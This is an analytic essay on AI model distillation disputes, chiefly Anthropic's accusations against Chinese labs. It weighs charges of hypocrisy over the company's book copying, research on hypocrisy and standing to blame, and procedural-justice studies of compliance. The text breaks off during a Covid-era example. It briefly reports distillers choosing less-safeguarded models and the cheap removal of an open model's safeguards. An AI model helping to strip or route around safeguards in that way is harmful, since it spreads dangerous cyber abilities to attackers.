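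The best example is Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers set out to copy the cyber abilities of American models before releasing GLM 5.3. It says they gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and switched to two models they considered less protected. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a US government standards institute identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

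However, the danger in this case comes from releasing a capable model with removable safeguards. The danger would be just as great if Zhipu had developed the model's abilities without help, and much smaller if Zhipu had kept the weights private and screened requests carefully. A rule aimed only at this danger would also cover American open-weight models, but not careful distillers. But the bans in the terms of service cover any competitor, including one that opens an account in its own name, pays full price and builds a safe product.

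Anthropic makes commercial arguments in the same documents. It complains that distillers acquire its abilities for a fraction of the time and cost, and Lawfare reports that its letter about Alibaba called the result "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". Its national security argument, that distillation helps Chinese labs get around US export controls on advanced chips, is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic cited the copying when it called for tighter controls (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Such controls might keep powerful AI from the Chinese army, but they would also handicap Anthropic's competitors.

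The money Anthropic has given up also doesn't show which motive is stronger. In October the company said it had lost meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. But those customers were using Claude to build cheaper substitutes for it, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to refuse them.

### The reaction

In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, published in Fortune the morning after the February accusation, Lichtenberg (2026) described the response as "notably skeptical". He mentioned Anthropic's settlement with authors and a separate case over its scraping of Reddit. One commenter on a Reddit forum about AI had answered the news with a line from The Office, "How the turn tables". In *It's hard to feel sorry for AI companies*, published in TechRadar in July, Collins (2026) wrote that China was giving the companies a taste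 of their own medicine.

In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accused the US government of a double standard. She wrote that it calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese labs train on American outputs. Her complaint is harder to dismiss as a joke at one company's expense because she is asking the government to apply the same rule to both countries' labs.

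In China, the state newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called the Alibaba accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought harvested Claude conversations, so he was hardly a neutral expert. After the White House accused Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). The technique is widespread in both countries, but that doesn't answer the allegation of fraud.

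Some in the Chinese industry had already decided against copying rivals. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his researchers from distilling other companies' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic's September list of seven labs does not include ByteDance.

Online mockery is poor evidence of what the public thinks. People who comment on an AI forum follow the subject unusually closely, they get attention by being funny, and readers who think Anthropic has a fair complaint may not bother to post. The jokes are also about the company rather than any policy, and somebody can enjoy Anthropic's embarrassment and still want the government to stop the copying. The comments do show that people who knew about the copyright disputes connected them to Anthropic's complaint without a pollster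 suggesting it. Journalists then passed the connection on to readers who may not have known about the disputes.

### Is distillation like scraping?

Developers who scrape websites and those who distill rivals' models both train on material without the owner's consent. Anthropic had refused consent more clearly than most website owners, through its terms and by not selling to China. Few website owners had refused when developers gathered their early data, but the difference shrank after 2023 as more sites barred AI crawlers. Authors whose books were in pirate libraries had never agreed to have them copied or used for training.

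Deception is the clearest difference. AI developers can usually download public pages without pretending to be someone else. If Anthropic is right, the distillers used false identities and stolen cards, and some also misled their own customers. Anthropic knew that the pirate libraries it used were illegitimate, but it didn't trick authors into handing over their books. However, it could have bought those books, as it later did with millions of others, while the Chinese labs had no honest way to buy access to Claude.

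A person who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms, but a crawler usually doesn't click to accept a website's terms. Many websites still have terms against using their content in a competing service, and if Henderson and Lemley are right, an AI developer's own ban may be hard to enforce too. Contracts also normally bind only the people who made them, so a lab that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, may not have broken any agreement with Anthropic.

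A distilled model competes with its source much more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. Direct competition counted heavily against ROSS, the legal search company that lost its fair use appeal in September, and by that standard a distiller is in a worse position than Anthropic. Authors can reply that cheap AI books may flood their market, as Judge Chhabria feared in the Meta case, and that a novelist is less able than Anthropic to absorb the loss.

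Copyright law favours distillers because it protects books but mostly not model outputs. On this basis, Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft or just learning. Toner describes the violation as a breach of contract, but adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as taking trade secrets by improper means. Paying for model access with a stolen card is a crime regardless of the legal status of the outputs.

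Distillation may also endanger people outside the dispute by spreading abilities that help attackers. Copying a novel does not create that risk by itself, although American developers built those abilities partly from scraped text.

Someone who thinks distillation is like training on other people's work can defend it with the developers' own arguments. Developers say that a model learns from books without storing them as a library would, that asking every owner is impractical, and that the public benefit outweighs the owners' objections. A distiller can likewise say that it doesn't take the weights, and Toner points out that distillation can't steal a model wholesale. It can also say that it had no prospect of getting permission, and that when it publishes its own model, the public gets a cheap alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee found American businesses adopting Chinese models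 because they are inexpensive and easy to customise. Henderson and Lemley say that companies that trained on scraped content want to avoid the same treatment.

The developers' best reply is that they object to fraud, to evading a restriction meant to protect national security, and to exposing other people to danger, rather than to learning from outputs as such. None of these wrongs becomes acceptable because the victim once behaved badly. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, and Toner notes that academics often distil commercial models without objection, as long as they don't build a commercial competitor. The law and policy journal Just Security adds that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, and that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less. The American public has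 an interest in that lead whatever it thinks of Anthropic.

A developer could defend scraping and still condemn the Chinese campaigns by arguing that anybody may train on material they obtained lawfully and honestly. This principle allows Anthropic to train on the second-hand books it bought and scanned, and it rules out the use of fraudulent accounts. But it also rules out Anthropic's library of pirated books, and it doesn't justify banning honest customers from training on Claude output they paid for. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore weak against the complaint about fraud, but much stronger against the ban.

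### What the charge changed

Accusations of hypocrisy don't seem to have slowed any policy. The mockery began in February, and the White House memo, the agencies' advisory and the House report all came afterwards. Officials had their own reasons to act against Chinese companies, so they didn't need to think well of Anthropic to do so.

The government has not taken the strongest measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Hypocrisy might have contributed to the delay, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Axios noted in April that the accusations could complicate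 President Trump's visit to Beijing, and sanctions could disrupt the many American businesses that use Chinese models. Chinese labs are still under pressure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing.

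Suspicion of the companies' motives was more visible in the argument over restrictions on developers. When Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, used its strong performance to argue against regulating American AI. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he blamed "bureaucratic controls" partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture". Within a week the White House publicly backed the same industry's complaint against Moonshot. Sacks used the developers' self-interest to argue against rules for American companies, but it did not stop the government from supporting them against a Chinese one. Toner also warned that companies might use the fear of theft as an excuse to withhold information about the dangers of their own models.

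The companies' reputations probably suffered, but the only evidence is a few articles and comment threads. The people who mocked Anthropic may never have had a high opinion of it.

Anthropic could enforce much of its ban without persuading anyone that the ban was fair. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says early evidence shows that new technical measures cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The measures also affect honest customers, as Toner had predicted. Some developers had to update their software, and the classifiers may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Even at that low rate, a business that sends a million requests a month could lose hundreds of them and still have to pay for some.

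## Why does hypocrisy anger people, and is it a reason to reject a rule?

The jokes about Anthropic's distillation complaint targeted the company and left open whether distillation does any harm. Charges of hypocrisy often criticize the speaker without addressing the claim. Someone who condemns music piracy and then downloads a pirated album does the same damage as someone who downloads it without comment, yet people usually think worse of the first. Psychologists have tried to explain why, and philosophers have asked whether the anger is justified and whether it gives anyone a good reason to ignore what the hypocrite said.

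### Hypocrisy as a false signal

One explanation is that hypocrites mislead people about themselves. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that condemning a wrong suggests to listeners that the speaker doesn't commit it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation on false pretences. They tested this in five experiments with short invented stories.

In the first experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read about four possible wrongs: doping on a track team, cheating in a chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project, and infidelity. Either the main character or somebody else condemned the behaviour, and some versions also revealed how the main character behaved. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only when they didn't know what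 the character had done. They seem to have treated the condemnation as evidence of how the character behaved. In the second experiment, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than directly denying having done it.

The third experiment compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants read, for example, about Becky, whose friend mentions that an acquaintance downloads music illegally. In one version Becky says this is morally wrong, in another she says she doesn't do it herself, and in a control version the story gives no reply. In all three, she then downloads music illegally. On a scale where higher is better, participants gave the hypocrites an average of 32, the liars 36 and the control characters 45. The small gap between hypocrites and liars nearly vanished when another researcher repeated the experiment with 338 people, although that was too few to detect such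 a gap reliably. The evidence is stronger that people rate hypocrites much lower than wrongdoers who stay silent.

The last two experiments tested the explanation. Some characters condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants rated these "honest hypocrites" no worse than characters who committed the same wrong without condemning it. Confessing to a different, equally serious wrong didn't help, presumably because it left the original false impression in place. Jordan took these results to suggest that false signalling fully explains why people dislike hypocrites.

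However, people sometimes react badly to candour. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people, including US government officials. The studies compared speakers who said that lying is never okay with speakers who said that it sometimes is, after both had told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the flexible speakers more harshly, although very few participants believed that lying is always wrong. They took the absolute statement as a better sign of future honesty, even after seeing the speaker break it. Unlike an honest hypocrite, who admits to falling short of a standard but still upholds it, a flexible speaker lowers the standard. If the result carries over from lying to copying, people might judge a developer less harshly for saying "we shouldn't have done that" than for saying that copying is sometimes fine. This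 is a guess, because the studies covered only honesty.

### Hypocrisy as an undeserved benefit

Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, thought deception was too narrow an explanation. In one study they cite, 75% of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed parent to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo, though few people would doubt that the parent meant it. Effron and his colleagues proposed that observers first notice that a person's words and deeds don't match, and then ask why. They see hypocrisy if they conclude that the person has claimed a moral benefit without earning it. Such benefits include looking or feeling virtuous, being trusted, and having the right to judge other people or influence their behaviour. A false signal is one way to claim such a benefit, so the newer account includes the older one.

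To tell the two apart, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, studied reactions to people who behave better in private than in public, and so don't trick anyone into thinking well of them. The first of their seven experiments, which had 3,468 participants in total, was about Noel Biderman, the founder of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Participants who learned that he was faithful to his wife rated him more hypocritical than those who didn't (5.23 against 4.62 on a seven-point scale), though they also thought better of him overall.

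Most of the later experiments described a man in a harmful industry who secretly did good. An executive whose firm helped sell tobacco seemed more hypocritical if he secretly fought tobacco addiction than if he secretly fought gambling addiction (3.64 against 3.08). The difference reappeared in an experiment that covered 20 kinds of organisation and included 317 people of 63 nationalities. In the final experiment, 1,008 people read about the head of a company that made addictive painkillers, who gave money anonymously to an art museum. They rated him most hypocritical when the gift relieved his guilt (5.33), and less when he still felt guilty (4.48) or when the story didn't mention guilt (4.76). His public conduct was the same in every version, so a false signal to other people can't explain why the ratings differed.

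These experiments show that people can see hypocrisy even when nobody was deceived. But the effects were modest. When O'Connor and colleagues pooled the comparable experiments, they found that the contradiction raised hypocrisy ratings by 0.44 standard deviations and lowered praise by 0.18. In the experiments on secret good deeds, average hypocrisy ratings mostly stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned slightly against calling the secret donor a hypocrite. The theory is also harder to refute than its rival, because almost any objection to a person can be restated as a claim that he got something he didn't deserve.

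The evidence for both accounts comes mainly from studies that use short stories about strangers. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a well-known 2007 study of moral double standards did not replicate in 2024. That study tested whether people apply double standards, not how observers judge them, but the failed replication is still a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment on this topic.

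### Two charges against AI developers

Critics make two charges against AI developers that are easily confused. One is that developers condemn rivals for copying when they have done the same themselves. The other is that a developer falsely presents itself as the careful company. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* makes the same distinction in general terms, between judging others more strictly than oneself and failing to meet standards one has claimed.

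The undeserved-benefit account fits the copying charge better. Judge Alsup's ruling had revealed Anthropic's pirated library eight months before the company's first detailed complaint about distillation. Critics who brought up the books clearly knew that Anthropic had not always respected authors' wishes. They objected that it claimed the right to judge others and, later, that it got a government's help. Hallsworth, a behavioural scientist who advises governments, considers double standards the most damaging kind of hypocrisy in *The Strange, Fascinating Psychology of Hypocrisy* because they undermine the principle of equal treatment. This is his opinion rather than an experimental result, but it would explain why people who were never fooled still got angry.

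Effron and colleagues report that people see less hypocrisy when the bad behaviour comes before the preaching, because they assume the person has reformed. People are also more forgiving of someone who has suffered for the behaviour he now condemns. Both findings ought to help Anthropic, which downloaded the books years before it complained about distillation and reached an expensive settlement with authors. But this only helps if people believe the company has changed its mind, and developers still maintain that they may train on published work without asking.

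The careful-company charge is closer to what Jordan and her colleagues studied. A developer that says it puts safety first can gain customers, staff and influence with legislators, and if the claim is false, it has misled all of them. Whether using unlicensed books makes the claim false depends on how broadly people read it. Effron and colleagues give the example of William Bennett, a former US drug czar and the editor of *The Book of Virtues*, who gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His opponents said he had preached virtue and practised vice, but his defenders pointed out that he had never spoken against gambling. Similarly, a critic can take "responsible AI" to cover authors' rights, while the developer says it was talking about weapons and cyberattacks.

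One study of share prices suggests that investors, at least, distinguish between promises related to a company's misconduct and unrelated ones. The companies in the study had been caught backdating stock options, which means falsifying an option's date to make it more valuable. Their shares fell further if they had earlier launched social responsibility schemes about corporate governance than if their schemes were about something else. By analogy, the pirated books should hurt Anthropic most when it talks about copying and less when it talks about biology.

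People's anger at hypocrisy also depends on their existing views. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024) reports that people accuse their enemies of hypocrisy and defend their allies, partly by seeing more or less similarity between what someone condemns and what they do. People can easily do this with AI companies, because they dispute whether distillation resembles scraping. In two studies with 962 people, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* found that participants blamed polluters more if the polluters had spoken up for the climate. The extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, also conclude that hypocrisy does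 not always bring extra blame. AI companies may find it hard to avoid that blame, since Dong et al. (2021) found that people judge hypocrisy more severely in competent people, whose inconsistency looks more deliberate and self-interested.

### Standing to blame

People who deserve blame can still resent hearing it from someone who did the same thing. In a 2006 paper on who may condemn terrorists, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that instead of denying a charge, people often challenge the critic's right to make it ("Look who's talking"). Philosophers say that such a critic lacks standing to blame, but they disagree about what makes a critic lose it.

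R. Jay Wallace, and later Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, used the idea of equality to explain why hypocrites lose the right to blame others. Fritz and Miller argue that people have this right because they accept that everyone is morally equal. Hypocrites reject that equality because they are disposed to blame others for things they excuse in themselves, and so they forfeit the right.

In *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, Piovarchy argues that this account disqualifies too many people from blaming others. A teacher who scolds one pupil and excuses another also treats people unequally, but people usually complain that she should be fairer, not that she has no right to scold anybody. The account also seems to disqualify people who blame themselves more than they blame others, which is odd. Piovarchy prefers an account that Patrick Todd defended, on which blame is objectionable when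 the blamer isn't committed enough to the values behind it. This explains why a reformed offender who has made amends may criticise others, but someone who would commit the same wrong at the first opportunity may not.

Todd suggested that there might be no deeper explanation, but Piovarchy tries to supply one. Much of morality resembles a public goods game, in which everyone does better if all contribute but each person does better still by holding back. Most people contribute only if they expect others to. Blame helps because the blamer risks retaliation and gives up the benefits of dealing with the person he blames, which shows that he cares about the norm and will enforce it. Hypocritical blame gives the same signal without the commitment. If it became common, people would stop using blame to judge whom to trust, so they have reason to object to it even when they personally lose nothing.

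*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (Jeffers and Schaefer, 2025) models this idea formally. In the model, a vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan, but the job is comfortable enough to attract meat-eaters who will lie. If every applicant claims to be vegan, the employer learns nothing from the claim, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. Social punishment of hypocrites can change that, because it makes lying riskier and has almost no effect on honest vegans. In the simplest case, a meat-eater who values the job at 10 and has a one in five chance of exposure will stop lying once the penalty exceeds 50. Only real vegans then make the claim, so the employer can believe it, which is called a separating equilibrium.

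Jeffers and Schaefer use the model to explain two odd features of hypocrisy. Ordinarily the moral value of what someone says and does is additive:

M(w, a) = m_w(w) + m_a(a)

Here w stands for the words and a for the action, and the overall judgment M is the sum of the judgments of each. Hypocrisy doesn't fit this pattern, because the good words make the judgment worse. For example, a person can admire veganism and have no objection to eating meat, yet still object to someone who praises veganism while eating meat. The objection is to the mismatch between words and action, so it doesn't depend on the content of either.

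That second feature matters a good deal for AI. Someone may think that training on books is harmless and that a ban on distillation is reasonable, and still object when the same company does both. The company could remove the mismatch either by asking authors for permission or by dropping its ban, and the charge of hypocrisy doesn't favor either option. So the charge alone doesn't show that the ban is a bad rule.

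Anthropic's standing to blame distillers depends on the norm it invokes. It has little if the norm is that nobody should train on other people's work without consent, and more if the complaint is about stolen payment cards and false identities. Schaefer says in University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) that understanding the purpose of the norm against hypocrisy helps people recognise its political misuse. Critics who would drop the charge of hypocrisy if Anthropic paid authors or allowed distillation are probably holding the company to its word, while those who would be satisfied by neither may just dislike the company.

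### Blaming people and making rules

Someone who loses the standing to blame others doesn't generally lose the authority to make rules. A traffic officer who speeds on her days off would sound absurd lecturing drivers about speeding, but she can still issue a valid ticket because her authority comes from her office. A landlord who smokes would sound just as absurd lecturing his tenants about smoking, but he can still ban it in his flats because he owns them.

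A developer's restrictions on users mostly resemble the landlord's rule. A company doesn't need a good moral record to block a biology question, though it would need standing if the refusal accused the biologist of planning something harmful. Restrictions on rivals involve far more blame, since Anthropic describes the distillers' conduct as attacks and asks the government to act on that description. The government can still adopt a good rule that a hypocrite suggested, because its authority to legislate doesn't come from Anthropic. Hypocrisy is hardly a problem for restrictions on developers, because the companies must obey those restrictions themselves.

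The copying dispute could also threaten a developer's authority by raising a complaint about ownership, which is separate from hypocrisy. If the landlord had stolen the house, his tenants could object that he had no right to make the rules. Some authors see AI models this way, though the courts have so far given them limited support.

A double standard can also point to a fault in the rule itself. Suppose a developer justifies its ban on distillation by saying that nobody should profit from another's work without consent, but trained its own model on authors' work without their consent. It must then either find a different justification for the ban or accept that those authors have a claim. This is a fair objection to the developer's reasoning, whether or not the person raising it admires the company.

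Most people probably don't separate these questions clearly. The tattooed parent in Effron's example made a rule and blamed nobody, yet three quarters of the students still called her a hypocrite. A developer may therefore lose perceived legitimacy even when its normative legitimacy is intact, although whether people then disobey is a separate question.

### When the messenger matters

Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". If a doctor who smokes tells a patient that smoking causes cancer, the doctor's habit doesn't change the evidence, which the patient can look up. Likewise, Anthropic's pirated library doesn't make it any safer to hand out instructions for a biological weapon. Where outsiders can check the reasons for a safety restriction, they should judge it by those reasons rather than by the company's character.

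People often can't check a developer's claims about danger for themselves. Much of the case for Anthropic's biology filter, for instance, rests on the company's own tests. When people have to rely on a developer's word, its record of honesty is relevant to whether they should believe what it says about the danger. That record is only indirect evidence about the danger itself.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this can make. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a danger is real before hearing from the developer. A sincere developer warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. A self-serving developer profits from the restriction and warns with probability 0.9 either way. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with,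 but initially thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the developer is sincere.

If the danger is real, both kinds warn with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the probability of a warning is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Her belief in the danger after a warning is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.34) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose a scandal lowers the chance that the developer is sincere to 0.3. The probability of a false warning rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, so a warning raises her belief from 0.5 to only about 0.58. Without any warning, a positive result from an independent test with the sincere developer's error rates would raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.90. The table also shows her belief after a warning followed by a positive test.

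| Chance that the developer is sincere | Belief after a warning | Belief after a warning and a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In this example, even a listener who is certain that the developer is self-serving only returns to 0.5, because the warning then provides no evidence either way. A developer's hypocrisy therefore doesn't justify concluding that the danger is imaginary. Distrust also matters much less once there is a test, which shrinks the gap between the first two rows from about 15 percentage points to under 4.

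The example is simplified. Real developers aren't purely sincere or self-serving, and a sincere one can be wrong more than a tenth of the time. The calculation also assumes that the developer's motives are unrelated to whether the danger exists, and that the test's errors are independent of the developer's, which would be false if the testers relied on the developer's data. Finally, it treats every warning as equally profitable. A self-serving company has less reason to warn when the resulting restriction loses it customers, as blocking biologists does. If it warned in such cases with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9, the more suspicious listener would end up at about 0.67 rather than 0.58.

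The largest assumption is that a copying scandal would lower the chance that a developer is sincere about safety from 0.7 to 0.3. By Bayes' rule, that requires unlicensed copying to be more than five times as likely from a self-serving developer as from a sincere one. This ratio seems too high for scraping, which was common across the industry. Suppose a sincere developer would have copied with probability 0.8 and a self-serving one with probability 0.9. Learning of the copying would then lower the chance of sincerity only to about 0.67, and belief in the danger after a warning would fall from 0.73 to 0.71.

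The public would also learn little from the record if the developer honestly believed that the copying was lawful, or if the people who obtained the books were not involved in the safety tests. A person can be careless about copyright and still fear engineered viruses. That fear might even lead him to copy in a hurry, hoping to build the technology before a less careful rival does.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, participants chose between more money for themselves and fewer electric shocks for a stranger. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was for other people to make similar harmful choices. Those who blamed others for what they had done themselves tended to be less motivated to help. In *Being good to look good*, Dong, Kupfer and colleagues found that among people who want a good reputation,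 those who describe themselves as moral may be more prone to double standards. If companies are at all similar, a developer's claim to be especially responsible is weak evidence that it is. But both findings are correlations among individuals, and neither study involved anyone warning of a danger.

Anthropic resisted telling the court exactly which books it had used for training. This is more informative than the copying itself because it bears more directly on whether the company is open with outsiders when openness might hurt it. The best evidence would be whether its past statements about danger included test results that hurt its own sales, and whether its earlier warnings turned out to be right.

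## Do people obey less when the rule-maker is unfair or breaks its own rules?

People who are angry at a hypocritical rule-maker may still follow its rules. Most of what researchers know about fairness and obedience comes from studies of policing. The evidence about rule-makers who ignore their own rules is more limited, and much of it comes from the Covid-19 pandemic and the climate debate.

### Tyler's model of obedience

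The American psychologist Tom Tyler set out the leading theory in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. It starts with an encounter, such as a traffic stop, in which a driver judges whether the officer treated her fairly. Procedural justice is Tyler's term for fairness in how an authority makes decisions rather than in what it decides. *Procedural Justice in Policing* (Nix, 2021) lists its four parts: respect, neutrality, a chance for people to be heard, and concern for their welfare. A driver who thinks the officer behaved fairly is more likely to see the police as legitimate, which researchers usually measure as trust in the police and a felt duty to obey them. That sense of duty then leads her to obey the law later, when no officer is around.

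Nix gives two reasons why procedure might matter so much. Most people don't know the law well enough to say what a fair outcome would be, so they look at how the officer reached the decision instead. Fair treatment also shows people that they belong to the society the officer represents, which makes them more likely to think they ought to obey its laws.

Deterrence theory, by contrast, assumes that people obey when they expect the punishment to outweigh what they would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose saving ten minutes is worth £5 to a driver, and speeding carries a 1% chance of a £100 fine. The expected fine is only £1, so the theory predicts that she will speed. Police can't watch every road, but a sense of duty works even where they aren't watching. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (Tyler et al., 2015) adds that authorities who relied mainly on sanctions failed to deal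 with public distrust.

People also obey rules because they agree with them. A driver who thinks speeding is wrong will slow down no matter what she thinks of the police. Legitimacy has a separate effect only when someone wants to break a rule, expects to get away with it, and sees nothing wrong with the act, but obeys anyway.

Tyler tested the theory in Chicago in the 1980s by interviewing 1,575 residents by telephone, and 804 of them again about a year later. He asked how often they broke each of six laws, including those against illegal parking, shoplifting and drunk driving. People who saw the police as more legitimate reported obeying the law more often, even after Tyler allowed for age, gender, race, income and education. But people's own sense of right and wrong predicted their behaviour better than legitimacy did.

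### How strong the links are

In *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, Walters and Bolger (2018) pooled correlations from 64 studies with 112,313 participants. A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. A few of the studies followed the same people over time, which makes it easier to tell what came first.

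| Link | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In the full set of studies, about 22% of the variation in legitimacy goes along with perceived fairness, but only about 2% of the variation in compliance goes along with legitimacy. These percentages are squared correlations. The link between legitimacy and compliance looks stronger in the studies over time, although that correlation drops from 0.23 to 0.19 after a correction for missing studies.

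In those studies, fairness predicted compliance only through legitimacy. With the other variables held constant, the link from fairness to legitimacy was 0.32 and the link from legitimacy to compliance was 0.22, which multiply to 0.07. If the links are causal, making the police seem one standard deviation fairer (roughly the distance from an average rating to one in the top sixth) would raise compliance by only 0.07 standard deviations. Where 90% of people obey a rule, an equally large fall in perceived fairness would reduce that to about 89%, assuming willingness to obey follows a bell curve.

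The correlation between legitimacy and compliance also varies widely around the average. Among the 27 national samples from the European Social Survey, it ranged from about zero in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain, while in a sample of 1,182 Dutch traffic offenders it was 0.37. The pooled figures may also understate the real link, because compliance is hard to measure. Researchers mostly rely on people's own accounts of their offences, and most people commit few serious ones.

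### Whether fairness causes obedience

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that this research had not shown that fair policing makes people more law-abiding. People with steady jobs and close families may both obey the law and think well of the police, without one causing the other. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who argues with an officer may get worse treatment. In an experiment by Nix and colleagues, officers who read about a disrespectful and uncooperative citizen were less likely to think it important to treat him fairly.

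Walters had found a similar problem when he followed more than a thousand young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy at 19. This reverses the first step in Tyler's model. But the group was unusual, and people who have had years of contact with the police may have settled views by 18.

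Tyler agreed that there were few experiments in policing but replied that experiments in other settings supported the theory well enough for police forces to act on it. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, answered that the shortage of randomised trials was not their main objection. They argued that people form their views of the law over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so one polite encounter is unlikely to change those views much. They also doubted that fairer policing would prevent robbery or assault, because people accept the laws against those crimes whatever they think of the police. They still thought fair treatment worthwhile for its own sake.

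Some randomised evidence supports Tyler. In an Australian trial, researchers randomly assigned some traffic checkpoints to use a procedurally fair script. Nix reports that drivers who got the script saw the police as more legitimate and said they were more willing to help them, but the survey did not measure whether they later broke the law. Posch, in a doctoral thesis using a Scottish trial and several online experiments, also concluded that procedural justice plays a central part. Other researchers have used written stories about police encounters. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, reviewed 20 independent studies of this kind and looked at whether the stories changed anything besides fairness. This is a difficulty because an officer who shouts may also seem incompetent.

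*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review that pooled 40 evaluations of police programmes with some element of fair treatment. The odds ratio for compliance and cooperation was 1.62, so if half of people cooperated in ordinary encounters, about 62% would cooperate in the fairer ones. The odds ratio for legitimacy was 1.58, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

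The most informative recent trial, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), tested intensive training for officers who patrolled high-crime places in several American cities. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime incidents fell by 14% relative to places with untrained officers. Residents in the trained officers' areas were less likely to see the police as harassing people, but there was no significant difference in how legitimate they thought the police were. So crime fell, as Tyler predicted, but without clear evidence of the increase in perceived legitimacy that was meant to cause it. Perhaps the surveys missed a small change in attitudes, or perhaps the training reduced crime by changing how officers worked in some other way.

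The trials make it fairly likely that people cooperate more when an authority treats them well. They provide much weaker evidence that people later obey the law because of a general belief that the authority is legitimate. A developer's reputation for hypocrisy would have to affect obedience through that kind of general belief.

### Dominic Cummings's lockdown journey

Research on fair treatment doesn't settle what happens when rule-makers break their own rules, because an officer can treat every driver fairly and still speed on her days off. Britain provided a test in 2020. On 22 May two newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled 420 km to a family property during the Covid-19 lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid. Other officials who had broken the rules had apologised and resigned, but Cummings did not, and the government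 defended him.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used a survey about the pandemic that was already running when the Cummings story broke. It analysed 220,755 responses given by 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. Confidence in England began to fall on 22 May and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement.

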